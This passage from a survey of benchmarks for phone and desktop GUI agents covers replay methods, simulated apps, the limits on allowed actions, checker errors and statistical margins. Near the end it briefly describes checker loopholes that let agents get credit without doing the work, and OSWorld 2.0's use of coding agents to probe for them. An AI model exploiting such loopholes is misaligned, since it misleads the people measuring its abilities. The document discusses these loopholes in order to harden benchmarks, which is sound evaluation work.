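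On everyday software, help adds less as models improve. In the simple model used earlier, k rises from 76% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 96% for Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that the newer model already knows most of the procedures. Its k is only 66% on scientific software, where help is most useful, though not in every program. Tutorials raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 18.3% to 62.4% in KAlgebra, a graphing calculator, but made no difference in the text editor TeXstudio.

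These tests leave out the search that DocOS requires. *OS-Symphony* (2026) is closer to DocOS because its agent has its own search component. With search, the agent's success rate on OSWorld's "Daily" tasks was 22.1% higher, in relative terms, than without it.

An agent may also do better if another model reads the help pages first. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini write new tutorials for the 110 tasks that already had human-checked ones, and found no significant difference in the agents' success between the two sets. A reviewer who compared 20 pairs of tutorials preferred Gemini's version in 17. The online tutorials explained a feature in general, while Gemini's tutorials named the files, menus and values that the agent would see on the screen.

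## Replaying a demonstration on a device

A replay follows known steps, whereas agents in DocOS choose every action. If a replay fails, the steps may be outdated, the software may have changed or the starting state may be wrong. Software testers have long used replay to check that common tasks still work in a new version of an app, and benchmark builders can use it to check their tasks.

### Three ways to repeat a tap

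The second step of the Wi-Fi task is a tap on "Network & internet". A program can repeat it in three ways:

```
coordinates   tap the point (540, 1210)
element       find the row with the text "Network & internet"
              and tap it
adaptive      give a model the instruction "Tap Network & internet"
              and the current screen, and let it choose the action
```

**Coordinates.** The program taps the recorded point without knowing what is there. This works even for custom controls that don't appear in the view hierarchy. For a screen of a different size, the program can scale the point:

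x′ = x · W′ / W

y′ = y · H′ / H

W and H are the width and height of the original screen, and W′ and H′ are those of the new one. If the recording came from a 1080 × 1920 screen, the tap moves to (360, 807) on a 720 × 1280 screen. This is correct only if the whole layout shrinks in proportion. Many Android layouts keep rows at about the same physical size and fit more of them on a larger screen, so the scaled point can land on a different row. The program won't detect the error and will continue with the remaining taps.

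To replay a tap by element, the program searches the current view hierarchy for the recorded text or identifier and taps the matching element, even if it has moved. Microsoft's Word pipeline similarly found controls by name. A text search fails if the vendor has renamed the element or the phone is set to another language, such as Hindi. An identifier comes from the app's code and stays the same in every language, but rows in a list often share one, and developers can change it. If the search finds nothing, the program can at least stop and report the failed step.

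In adaptive replay, a model can guess that "Internet" has replaced "Wi-Fi", close a pop-up, or leave a switch alone if it is already on. *Prompt2Task* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, built because fixed sequences soon go out of date and because the steps depend on the phone model, the app version and the open page. The system succeeded on 95.24% of requests, compared with 22.28% for a baseline, but users stepped in an average of 0.69 times per new task. A model also makes its own mistakes, and if it succeeds by another route, the run does not show that the original steps work.

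| Change since the recording | Coordinates | Element | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different screen size | Often taps the wrong place | Usually works | Usually works |
| List scrolled elsewhere | Taps the wrong row | Works if the program can scroll | Usually works |
| Different language | Works unless longer labels move the rows | Text search fails, identifier may work | Works if the model knows the language |
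| New app version | Fails if the target has moved | Fails if the text or identifier has changed | Often works, sometimes by a new route |
| Pop-up | Taps the pop-up | Stops if it can't find the target | Can close it, but may press the wrong button |
| Slow loading | Taps too early | Works if the program waits for the element | Works if the model waits |
| Wi-Fi already on | Turns it off | Turns it off, unless the program checks the switch first | Can leave it on |

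### How often recorded sessions replay

Before language models could adapt the steps, Lam, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Record and Replay for Android*, compared three coordinate-based tools on 13 common tasks in Facebook, a file manager and the messaging app WeChat. On the phones used for recording, the results were:

| Tool | Worked every time | Worked sometimes | Never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
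| RERAN | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| appetizer | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| monkeyrunner | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Some failures had causes other than inaccurate recording. Android reordered the apps in its sharing menu, so RERAN sent a photo to the wrong app. A WeChat page loaded too slowly for appetizer, which succeeded after the researchers increased the delay between actions to 30 seconds. Monkeyrunner couldn't record long presses, which four of the five WeChat tasks needed.

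On phones with other screen resolutions, none of the tools could replay any of the WeChat tasks. Appetizer did best on Facebook, where it replayed three of the four tasks on two other phones. On one of them, though, it typed "Gest" instead of "Test". RERAN failed on all four Facebook tasks, even on a phone with the same resolution as the original. It replays low-level touchscreen events, which presumably differ between phones.

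Later tools addressed some of these problems. *SARA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019) responded directly to the 2017 results with a tool that records elements and timing. *Cross-Device Record and Replay for Android Apps* (Li, Jiang and Xu, 2022) used a search algorithm to transfer recordings between devices. The tool in *Towards Efficient Record and Replay* (2023) waits until a model classifies the screen as fully drawn. It replayed all 23 of its WeChat tasks on both the original device and different ones.

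Replay still isn't fully reliable. Song, Mansur and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Mimic Me?*, tried to record 34 common tasks and 90 bugs that don't crash the app, and replayed each successful recording five times. A case failed if the tool couldn't record and replay it reliably:

| Tool | What it records | Common tasks failed | Bugs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayKit | Touch events | 0% | 14% |
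| RERAN | Touch events | 6% | 28% |
| V2S | A video of the screen, from which it infers the taps | 27% | 50% |
| SARA | Elements and touches | 35% | 60% |
| All four | | 17% | 38% |

The common tasks are the closer match to help articles. Half of SARA's 12 failures on these tasks happened during recording, when the software it uses to monitor apps broke down, so its poor result doesn't show that coordinates are the better method. Finding elements requires closer access to an app than sending touches does, and that access can fail too.

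Song and colleagues suggest that the bugs were harder because they involve more complex cases, but the length of the recordings may explain much of the difference. V2S's videos of bugs and crashes lasted about 40 seconds, compared with 20 for common tasks. If each 20 seconds carried the same independent risk of failure, V2S would fail on about 46% of the longer recordings, which is close to its actual failure rate of 50%.

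### AgentTrek: a model replays web tutorials

In *AgentTrek*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) used adaptive replay to produce training data for web agents. Their tutorials came from RedPajama, a public collection of web text, so vendors probably didn't write most of them. Simple rules reduced 20.8 billion entries to 68.8 million, and a trained classifier picked out about 18.8 million likely tutorials. GPT-4o mini rewrote tutorials in a standard form with the task, any prerequisites, numbered steps and the expected result.

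GPT-4o then followed the steps on live websites, using screenshots and the accessibility tree. The system saved its reasoning, the page's structure and the exact actions, and a second GPT-4o call judged the run. From 23,430 tutorials, the team obtained 10,398 approved runs on 127 websites, with an average of 12.1 steps. That is a yield of 44%, although the paper's cost calculation uses a replay success rate of 39.9%:

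cost of 1,000 approved runs = $0.886 / 0.275 + ($215.359 + $3.104) / 0.399 ≈ $551

The first term is the cost of rewriting 1,000 tutorials, divided by the share that are about websites. The second is the cost of replaying and judging 1,000 tutorials, divided by the success rate. An approved run therefore costs about 55 cents, and about 60% of the money spent on replaying and judging goes to runs that the judge rejects. By comparison, Spider2-V's annotators needed about four hours per task, though they also wrote a set-up script and a final-state check.

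The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 84.0% of the time, but its instructions are lenient. They allow it to approve a run that omits the final save, completes only one of two subtasks, or contains more than eight correct actions. These rules make some sense for training data, since an almost complete run still contains useful steps, but a benchmark that used them would count unfinished tasks as solved. The judge also relies on the task description, the actions and the agent's reasoning, so its verdict can be wrong if the agent misreads the screen.

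In a separate test of 400 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 208 (52%) with the tutorials and 63 (about 16%) with only the goals. The gain is far larger than any in DocOS, partly because GPT-4o could select elements by number from the accessibility tree, while the DocOS models had to locate them on a screenshot. The tutorials also gave the address of the right website, so the agent didn't have to find it.

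Adaptive replay doesn't work for every old tutorial. One explained how to book a restaurant table in Boston for April 22. When the agent tried it, the calendar showed October 2024, and the agent clicked around looking for April, which had already passed.

### Returning the device to its starting state

An emulator snapshot lets every run of the Wi-Fi task start with Wi-Fi off, because it saves the virtual phone's settings, apps and files.

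A device snapshot doesn't include data on a company's servers. If an agent deletes an email in Gmail, restoring the phone won't bring the message back. PixelHelp has 38 Gmail tasks, so anyone running them repeatedly would also have to reset the account. The WeChat developers whom Lam and colleagues consulted considered state the most important property of a replay tool, because their tests depended on details such as an account's balance and whether two users were friends.

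*MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the servers under the researchers' control too. It replaces commercial services such as Slack and X with open-source alternatives (Mattermost and Mastodon) that run on the researchers' own computers, so the evaluator can look up a sent message or a new post directly in the app's database. It does this for 95 of the 201 tasks. The tasks span 20 apps, and each run starts from a snapshot that already contains contacts, text messages, emails, calendar events and files. In December 2025, the best system completed 51.7% of the tasks, while the best agents exceeded 90% on AndroidWorld, an older benchmark.

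Open-source apps differ from the ones most people use. For *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built imitations of 17 popular apps, including Amazon, WeChat and YouTube, and wrote 557 tasks for them. Developers specified the data and pages, coding agents wrote the apps, and people corrected them. Ten pages of the Uber Eats imitation took 23 rounds of correction, but only 2 hours and 22 minutes. Before each task, the test program clears the app and loads that task's starting data, whereas in the real apps, search suggestions and shopping cart contents can differ between runs.

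The imitations look fairly realistic. In 35.7% of blind comparisons of screenshot sequences, people couldn't decide which app was real. When they did decide, they chose correctly about 85% of the time.

The copies also leave out pages that no task needs and show a "page under development" notice instead. A lost agent can learn from this notice that it has taken a wrong turn, which it couldn't do in a real app. In an audit of 654 runs, 28 reached such a page and still succeeded. GPT-5 had 16 of these successes in its 218 runs. It completed a third of the whole benchmark, so if it did about equally well on the audited apps, the notices could have contributed to as many as a fifth of its successes. Feng and colleagues consider these counts an upper limit, because an agent might have recovered without the notice.

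Neither benchmark takes its tasks from help articles. An article about Amazon might still work in the copy of Amazon if the copy includes every page the article mentions. But the copy won't change when Amazon does, so someone would have to update it or keep the old version of the article. The copies also leave out network delays, loading failures and live recommendations, which makes runs repeatable but omits conditions that agents must handle on a real phone.

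### Checking tasks before release and after updates

Before MobileWorld was released, annotators carried out every task themselves and ran the evaluator on the result to confirm that the task was possible. They had up to five attempts at each task, and a task that never passed went back for revision. This check also exposes errors in the set-up and scoring. However, a task that passes only on the fifth attempt may still have unclear instructions.

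An evaluator that accepts everything would also accept a correct run, so *AppSim-Bench*'s reviewers also made deliberate mistakes, as Spider2-V's annotators had done. They found no wrong verdicts. Such checks make it easier to interpret the 159 tasks that none of the 19 tested agents solved. One of these tasks is to find the total price of the three most expensive items in a long Amazon cart. Every total the agents gave was too low, apparently because they hadn't looked through the whole list.

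Replay can also show when an app update has broken a task. For this purpose, the stricter element-based method is useful because it fails when a label disappears. An adaptive replay might find a way around the change and hide it. Running both separates the likely causes:

| Element-based replay | Adaptive replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Not needed | The recorded steps still work |
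| Fails | Succeeds | The task is still possible, but the steps are outdated |
| Fails | Fails | The feature may be gone, or the model may have made a mistake, so a person should check |

Unreliable replay causes false alarms. If each of PixelHelp's 187 recordings had a 10% chance of failing for a temporary reason, about 19 would fail after an update that changed nothing. Running each recording three times and reporting only those that fail every time would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.2, if the failures are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, a menu stayed in the wrong order from one run to the next. Replaying the recordings after each update would also show how quickly help articles go out of date.

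### Running PixelHelp tasks live again

The live test of 35 PixelHelp goals by Bishop and colleagues wasn't a replay, because the agents, which used PaLM 2, chose their own actions. The study asked whether agents do better if they keep written notes on what they have done, what the screen shows, what has gone wrong and whether the task is complete. It compared three ways of prompting the model:

| Prompting method | Goals completed without notes | With notes |
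|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions, no examples | 16 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Several sampled lines of reasoning, followed by a vote | 15 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Alternating reasoning and action (ReAct) | 21 of 35 | 24 of 35 |

Notes helped with all three methods. With direct instructions and no notes, the agent failed 19 goals, all because it stopped too early. Adding notes reduced these early stops to four.

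The notes helped partly because an agent's commands don't always have the intended effect. In a sample of 40 tasks from PixelHelp and two other collections, about 15% of the actions on the device differed from the ones the agent had chosen, for example because the grounding component picked the wrong element. An agent that only remembers its commands will then be wrong about what it has done.

The study doesn't report how many outdated goals it rejected, so it doesn't show how much of PixelHelp still works. The best indication remains the 67 instructions that AutoTask could still use in 2023.

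## Which tasks and actions the benchmarks leave out

Some tasks drop out of a benchmark when the software changes, as many of PixelHelp's had by 2023. Many others never enter the benchmark because the builders can't record them, can't score them, or never find them in a help article. The table compares the seven cases, with two rows for Microsoft's pipeline because its two teams made different choices.

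| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Tasks kept | Who performed them | Record | Actions allowed | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows help articles (2009) | Microsoft's support site | 128 articles | The learning program | Correct actions, written by hand | Left-click, right-click, double-click, type | Match with the written actions |
| PixelHelp (2020) | Google's Pixel help | 187 | Annotators, on an emulator | Touches, view hierarchies | Click, type, swipe | Complete and Partial Match |
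| RUSS (2021) | 22 help centres | 80 | One author, in a browser | Page DOMs, labelled actions | Open an address, click, enter, read, say, ask | Match for each instruction |
| UGIF (2022) | Google's support site | 523 articles, in eight languages | Annotators, on a virtual phone | Screenshots, view hierarchies, actions | Tap, toggle, scroll, home, back, prompt the user, finish, report an error | Exact match |
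| Microsoft's Word pipeline (2024) | Documentation, WikiHow, Bing queries | 2,192 runs | A program, from GPT-4's calls | Screenshots, actions, changes to the file | Clicks, functions such as selecting text | Match with stored steps, or a model's verdict on live runs |
| GUI-360° (2025) | Search queries, websites, in-app help | 17,189 runs | An agent using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Screenshots, lists of controls, actions, reasoning | Click, type, drag, scroll, Office functions | Match for each step |
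| Spider2-V (2024) | Official tutorials, two older benchmarks | 494 | Annotators, in a virtual machine | Set-up scripts, checks | Any Python code | Final-state check |
| DocOS (2026) | Manuals for 20 applications | 817 | Annotators, in the software | Written steps, address of the help page | 16, including drag and keyboard shortcuts | Task completion |

The actions a benchmark allows tend to depend on how it scores the agent. Most of the benchmarks that compare an agent's actions with a stored sequence allow only a few kinds of action. Spider2-V and DocOS don't match individual clicks, so they can let the agent do nearly anything a mouse and keyboard can do. GUI-360° is an exception because it matches actions but also allows drags and function calls.

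Benchmark size depends mostly on whether people or models carried out the tasks. The benchmarks that used people have between 80 and 817 tasks, while the two Microsoft projects, which used models, have thousands.

### Why builders restrict the actions

Some teams explain their choices. Li and colleagues could not include physical buttons because of their emulator, and they wanted tasks that a program could run without the user. Mu and colleagues wanted a set small enough for models to learn that still covered common office work. Xu and colleagues based their six actions on a survey of customer service tasks. Liu and colleagues wanted agents to operate the computer as a person would, so they modelled their 16 actions on those of OSWorld.

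Venkatesh and colleagues don't say why UGIF has only eight actions, and Branavan and colleagues (2009) don't say why they use only four commands. The format of their data may be the reason. UGIF stores a tap as the number of one element, and each of Branavan and colleagues' commands takes one Windows object. A drag has a start and an end, and a pinch needs two fingers moving at once, so neither fits in a record with only one element or object.

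Limiting each action to one element also keeps the number of possible answers down. The web pages in RUSS have 689 elements on average, so a click has about 689 possible targets. A drag from one element to another would have 689 × 688, or about 474,000, possible pairs. A model could choose the start and end separately, but an annotator would have to label both, and the scorer would need a rule for how close each must be to its label.

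A small set of actions probably also makes recordings easier to compare. In many phone apps, people can delete an item by pressing and holding it and then tapping a bin icon, or by opening it and tapping "Delete". If annotators can only tap, they will all record the second route, so exact-match scoring has a single right answer.

The ask action in RUSS and the prompt action in UGIF help keep personal data out of the recordings, though neither team gives this as its reason for including the actions.

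### What the missing actions remove

Neither of the two phone benchmarks has an action for a long press, a drag or a pinch. DocOS runs on a desktop, where some of these have an equivalent:

| Action | A task that needs it | PixelHelp | UGIF | DocOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long press | Moving an app icon | No | No | Yes, by holding the mouse button |
| Drag | Trimming a video | No | No | Yes |
| Pinch | Zooming in on a photo with two fingers | No | No | No |
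| Free typing | Naming a photo album | Only words copied from the article | Only by prompting the user | Yes |
| Hardware keys | Restarting a phone that has frozen | No | Home and back only | Keyboard keys |

Li and colleagues came across actions outside their model's set of operations when they labelled AndroidHowTo. Annotators could mark an action as a click, a swipe, an input or "Others", but the model has no operation for "Others". The annotators could therefore label an instruction to press and hold an icon in the training text, even though the model could not carry it out.

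A missing action can also look like a model's mistake. PaLM invented a `select` command when the instruction was to select some emails. Venkatesh and colleagues correctly count this as a hallucination, but the model had interpreted the instruction correctly. UGIF has no command for selecting something, and the right answer was presumably to prompt the user.

DocOS's published examples give a rough idea of how much real documentation these limits exclude. Six of them come from the manuals for Anki (flashcards), Blender, Element (a chat program), Grafana (monitoring dashboards), IntelliJ IDEA and Notepad++ (a text editor). Together they have 39 steps:

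| What the step needs | Steps | PixelHelp's actions | UGIF's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Typing text that the manual supplies | 4 | Yes | By prompting the user |
| The user's own choices, data or files | 14 | No | By prompting the user |
| A key or keyboard shortcut | 3 | No | By prompting the user |
| No action (advice or background) | 2 | Not needed | Not needed |

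PixelHelp's actions can express 20 of these steps, or about half. But Li and colleagues kept a task only if a program could execute all of it, so only the Anki task would qualify. UGIF's actions would allow all six tasks to be kept, but the user would have to do 21 of the 37 steps that require an action.

This is only an illustration. Some steps could go in a different row, since Blender's menus, for example, offer the same views as its keys. Phone articles would probably do much better, because phones have few keyboard shortcuts and most of their help pages consist of instructions to tap.

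The difference between half of the steps and one task in six comes from dropping a whole task when any step doesn't fit. If the actions can express 95% of steps and the steps are independent, the formula used earlier for RUSS's whole tasks gives the share of tasks the benchmark keeps as 81% for four-step tasks, 66% for eight-step tasks and only 9% for 46-step tasks.

### What vendors write about

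Even with a complete action set, a benchmark built from help articles would contain only the tasks that vendors chose to explain, which are mostly the intended uses of their own products. All 12 apps in UGIF come from Google, as do Gmail, Chrome and Photos in PixelHelp. Google has little reason to publish a guide to moving a photo library to a competitor, or to using an app in ways its designers didn't intend.

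The choice of vendor also affects how easy the screens are to read. Venkatesh and colleagues mention that every app in UGIF has text descriptions for its icons, which not all Android developers provide. UGIF will therefore be easier than a phone full of other companies' apps for an agent that relies on the view hierarchy. The instructions are also written in an unusually uniform style, since they all come from one support site and none from forums. Every recording starts at the home screen, although someone who needs help may well be stuck in the middle of an app.

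Venkatesh and colleagues chose to cover a few popular apps in depth rather than train an agent in simple skills that work across many apps, such as searching or deleting. They did so because new users often ask how to do something specific in a particular app, and help articles explain how to do such tasks.

Help articles also tend to stay within one application. In DocOS, each of the 20 applications has its own documentation site, and most of the published examples use only that application. One exception, from the manual for the business software Odoo, begins with creating an app on Facebook's developer site so that people can sign in to Odoo with their Facebook accounts. Spider2-V averages 2.5 applications per task because many of its tutorials cover tools built to connect other tools.

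The lack of tasks that span applications is sometimes due to a benchmark's own filter rather than to vendors. Mu and colleagues give an example of typical desktop work: find a table in a document, transform its cells in Excel and copy the results into PowerPoint. Their filter would remove this task because it needs more than one application. That rule accounts for about two thirds of the rejected Word tasks and about half of the rejected Excel and PowerPoint tasks. Most of these tasks started as search queries, so people evidently ask for them.

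The procedures are mostly short. The median task in PixelHelp has four steps. The average is 6.7 steps in DocOS and 7.6 in GUI-360°, and even DocOS's hard tasks average only 11.6. Vendors have good reason to keep articles short, because people have to follow them while looking back and forth between the instructions and the software. But people's work may take more steps than a single article covers.

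### Tasks from users and everyday apps

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) based the 184 tasks in *MYPCBENCH* on what people ask an assistant to do. They read 2,749 anonymised and paraphrased requests from the online community around OpenClaw, an AI personal assistant, and turned some of them into tasks. The tasks run on a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, the manager in the television series *The Office*. His 17 web applications contain 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails and 402 food orders, and the records agree with one another. A trip he took, for example, appears in his bookings, bank account and calendar.

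One task is to find out how much Scott usually tips on food deliveries. No vendor could answer this in a help article, because the answer depends on his past orders. In another task, the agent must send a colleague $100, but only after confirming in a different application that she is among his contacts. A bank's help page would explain how to send the money but not how to look up the contact in the other application.

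About 35% of the tasks are limited actions of this second kind, which are the closest to help articles, and another 7% look up a single personal fact. The remaining 58% require the agent to coordinate several actions, combine information or find a pattern in it. Across all tasks, 68% involve more than one application, with a maximum of 19.

They also take more steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models tested, averaged 46.5 steps per task. The agent that collected GUI-360° averaged 15.4, including failed runs. The two agents used different models and tools, so the threefold difference is only approximate. Neither figure is directly comparable to the number of steps in a help article, because agents also wait, check their work and make mistakes.

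Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55.4% of all tasks but only 36% of those with seven or more applications. GPT-5.5's success rate dropped from 29.3% to 4.5% on the same comparison. Newer models would probably score higher, but these drops suggest that working across many applications adds a difficulty that a benchmark built from short, single-application articles can hardly measure.

*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 350 tasks in 94 commercial Android apps chosen for their download rankings and numbers of active users, with more tasks for the more popular apps. The best model completed 62.0% of the tasks.

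Phone help articles typically explain how to change a setting, but such tasks are a small part of this benchmark. They belong to a category that also includes purchases, bookings and navigation, and the whole category makes up 22.3% of the tasks. Another 49.4% involve finding or comparing information, and 28.3% involve creating something or communicating. Some instructions are as vague as "play something funny", but 64.6% of the tasks have at least three constraints.

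The video editor CapCut appears in 31 tasks, more than any other app, and the photo editor Meitu appears in 30. Editing often involves dragging the end of a clip or pinching to enlarge part of a picture, so an agent with only UGIF's actions would probably struggle with many of these tasks.

These benchmarks have selection biases of their own. Members of OpenClaw's community already use an AI assistant and may ask for more ambitious things than most phone owners. Jang and colleagues also dropped requests that needed an application outside their collection or that a virtual machine couldn't carry out, such as "call my mom". PixelHelp leaves out the power button for much the same reason. Sui and colleagues chose apps based on usage data but designed the tasks themselves, so an app's popularity doesn't show that people often want the particular task.

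### The case for restriction

The broader benchmarks take more work to build and are harder to score. Coding agents built 17 working web applications for MyPCBench, and at least two authors reviewed every task. A correct result can take many forms, so each task has its own list of criteria (1,191 across all tasks), which a model judges one by one. For UGIF, by contrast, annotators recorded each task by following an article on a virtual phone, so a simple program can score an agent by comparing its taps with the recorded ones.

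AndroidDaily's evaluator is also a model, because commercial apps don't expose their internal data. It agreed with human evaluators 87.37% of the time. PixelHelp's scorer can reject a valid alternative, but it does so consistently and the reason is easy to see.

Benchmarks can also make testing safer by leaving out risky tasks, handing certain steps to the user and running the rest on a virtual device. Limiting the agent to a short list of gestures adds little protection, because a single tap can pay for something or delete an account. AndroidDaily uses real commercial apps and has explicit rules against actions such as making a final payment when the user only asked for a preview. Its evaluator reviews the run afterwards, so it can fail an agent for paying but can't reverse the payment.

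Short tasks made up of taps and switches are a reasonable test for an agent that guides beginners through a phone's settings. The restrictions do more harm when readers treat the score as a measure of general ability. Benchmark builders can make that less likely by reporting how many tasks they remove. Mu and colleagues published the share of tasks rejected for each reason, so readers can see that the rule against second applications removed far more tasks from GUI-360° than the rule against software updates.

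## What the scores can and cannot show

A benchmark's scorer can reject correct work or accept faulty work, and a few hundred tasks give only a rough estimate of an agent's ability. Even an accurate score leaves out much of what a user cares about.

### A correct route that scores zero

Suppose an agent receives the goal-only instruction "Turn on Wi-Fi". It swipes down from the top of the home screen to open the quick-settings panel and taps the Wi-Fi icon, which switches Wi-Fi on. Scored as in PixelHelp, against the four recorded taps, the run looks like this:

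| Step | Recorded action | Agent's action | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLICK the "Settings" icon | SWIPE down from the top | No |
| 2 | CLICK "Network & internet" | CLICK the Wi-Fi icon | No |
| 3 | CLICK "Wi-Fi" | None | No |
| 4 | CLICK the Wi-Fi switch | None | No |

An agent that turns on Wi-Fi in half as many actions as the recorded run can score 0 on both Partial Match and Complete Match, which requires every action to equal the recorded one. A final-state check would pass this run. An agent that opened the camera and stopped would also score 0 on both metrics, so the scores don't distinguish the two runs.

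If the evaluator shows the agent one stored screen at a time, the agent can't finish its route. After the swipe, it receives the second recorded screen, the main list of settings, which has no quick-settings panel. A sensible agent would then tap "Network & internet" and follow the recorded path from there, scoring a Partial Match of 0.75. So the agent's score depends heavily on how the evaluator runs the test.

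Venkatesh and colleagues have a good reply to this objection for UGIF. Their system is for a beginner who has asked how to do something and watches where the system taps. If the article describes the Settings menu and the system opens a different panel, the user can't compare the two and doesn't learn where the related settings are, so the route is part of the task. The route matters much less to someone who only wants Wi-Fi on. A benchmark could serve both users by reporting one score for reaching the goal and another for following the article, in which case the agent in the example would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

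### How much of a score is chance

On PixelHelp, the UGIF system scored 71.1% and Seq2Act 70.6%, which is 133 tasks against 132. If the 187 tasks were a random sample of the tasks in Google's phone help, the 95% margin of error for Seq2Act's score would be

1.96 × √(0.706 × 0.294 / 187) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The system's success rate on all such tasks could plausibly be from 64% to 77%, so a difference of one task is too small to show which system is better. On UGIF's 265 test articles, the English score of 48.6% has a margin of error of about 6.0 points.

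Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. For a system that solves 70% of tasks, a margin of two points would take about 2,000 tasks. Few of the benchmarks built from help articles come near that size, and some have fewer independent tasks than they list. UGIF's test set has 2,120 combinations of article and language, but all eight language versions of an article share the same screens and correct actions. Spider2-V's 494 tasks are probably 247 scenarios counted twice. For an agent that solves 14% of them, the margin is 3.1 points if all 494 are independent and 4.3 points if the two tasks in each pair always succeed or fail together.

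An agent's score also changes from one run to the next. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks and got 90.8%, with a variation of 1.8 points, or about one task. A ranking based on single runs can easily reverse two agents whose scores are this close.

The margin of error doesn't cover bias in the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues dropped every instruction that left a choice to the user, so PixelHelp isn't a random sample of Google's help pages. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't remove that bias.

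### Correct runs marked as failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five live benchmarks had marked as failures. They took all the runs from public collections that include each agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across types of application.

GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently reviewed all 150 runs and classified each as a real agent failure, correct work rejected by the checker, a broken task, or unclear. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 where the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. When the two groups agreed, their label was final, and when they disagreed, a majority vote decided it. For the other 46 runs, the team used the label both models had chosen.

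| Benchmark | Failures audited | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (the same, with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions on the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
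| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, 10.7% because of checker errors and 4.7% because of broken tasks. On OSWorld, which uses final-state checks like those in Spider2-V, checker errors made up 14.0% of the failures, mostly because a check didn't allow for another valid solution. Final-state checks therefore reduce the problem of alternative routes but don't remove it, since a task can have more than one correct final state. One broken OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, a search engine returned an error and the agent then ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out.

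WorkArena runs on ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, and its checkers read specific records and fields in the ServiceNow database. None of their 24 verdicts was wrong, which is encouraging for benchmark builders who can inspect an application's data. But a checker with a true error rate of 12% would make no errors in 24 runs about 5% of the time. Dong and colleagues warn that the figures for individual benchmarks are rough, and even the overall rate has a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%.

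The reviewers also disagreed with each other. On the 104 runs that all of them labelled, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other group of people judged 20.2% wrong. Those runs were chosen to be difficult, so agreement would have been higher on a random sample.

Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 checker errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Benchmark builders who keep only a log of clicks will therefore have trouble telling later which failures were real.

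The 15.3% can't be assumed to hold for other agents, because the share of wrong verdicts should rise as agents improve. Suppose a checker rejects every correct solution on 5% of tasks, chosen at random. An agent that correctly solves half the tasks scores 47.5%, and about 5% of its failures are checker errors. An agent that correctly solves 95% scores about 90%, and checker errors account for 49% of its failures. A failure by a high-scoring agent is therefore weak evidence against it until someone has reviewed the run.

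### Faulty runs marked as successes

All 150 runs in the audit were recorded failures, so it couldn't find a faulty run that a checker had passed. Let s be the reported success rate, m the share of failures that were really successes, and f the share of successes that were really failures. The true rate is then

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)m

Suppose an agent's reported success rate is 50%, and 10.7% of its reported failures were actually successes. Its true success rate is then 55% if every reported success is real, 50% if 10.7% of the reported successes were actually failures, and 45% if 20% were. The audit estimates only how many reported failures were actually successes, which isn't enough to tell whether scores are too low or too high.

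*ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how false successes arise, using the task of buying the cheapest wireless mouse in a shopping app. One agent sorts the results by price and picks the first, while another picks a mouse without sorting. Both end on a purchase screen that shows a wireless mouse, so a check of the last screen passes both, although the second agent has probably chosen a more expensive mouse.

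ProBench has more than 200 tasks in 34 Chinese and English apps. Some tasks require particular steps along the way, and for those the evaluator receives a description of each click as well as the last screenshot. People judged the evaluator's verdicts correct 89.7% of the time when the descriptions came from the accessibility tree, and 94.1% of the time when a model produced them by comparing the screens before and after each click. For tasks that can be judged from the last screen alone, the figure was 96.0%.

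This evaluation can also fail an agent that bought the right mouse, if the agent found the lowest price by scrolling through every result instead of sorting the list. Checking the price of the mouse would judge both agents correctly, but the evaluator would need to know the lowest price at that moment, which is difficult in a live shop. The example doesn't show how often false successes occur, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure their rate in other benchmarks.

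*OSWorld 2.0* looked for such loopholes before releasing its tasks. It gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route, where the evaluator checks only the places along the way, so a driving route would pass. It used coding agents to write tests that tried to get credit without doing the work, and reviewed runs by strong agents for unanticipated shortcuts. Builders of benchmarks from help articles could do the same with little extra work, since each article already lists the steps that a shortcut would skip.

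### Remembering the help article

Any large model released after a help article was published was probably trained on it. An agent that turns on Wi-Fi when given only the goal may have worked out the steps from the screen or memorized Google's instructions, and it gets the same score either way. Memorization is fine for someone who just wants the task done, but it is a problem when researchers use the score as evidence that an agent can read documentation or use unfamiliar software.

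Memory could also help explain why documents added so little in DocOS, though weak execution accounts for much of that result.

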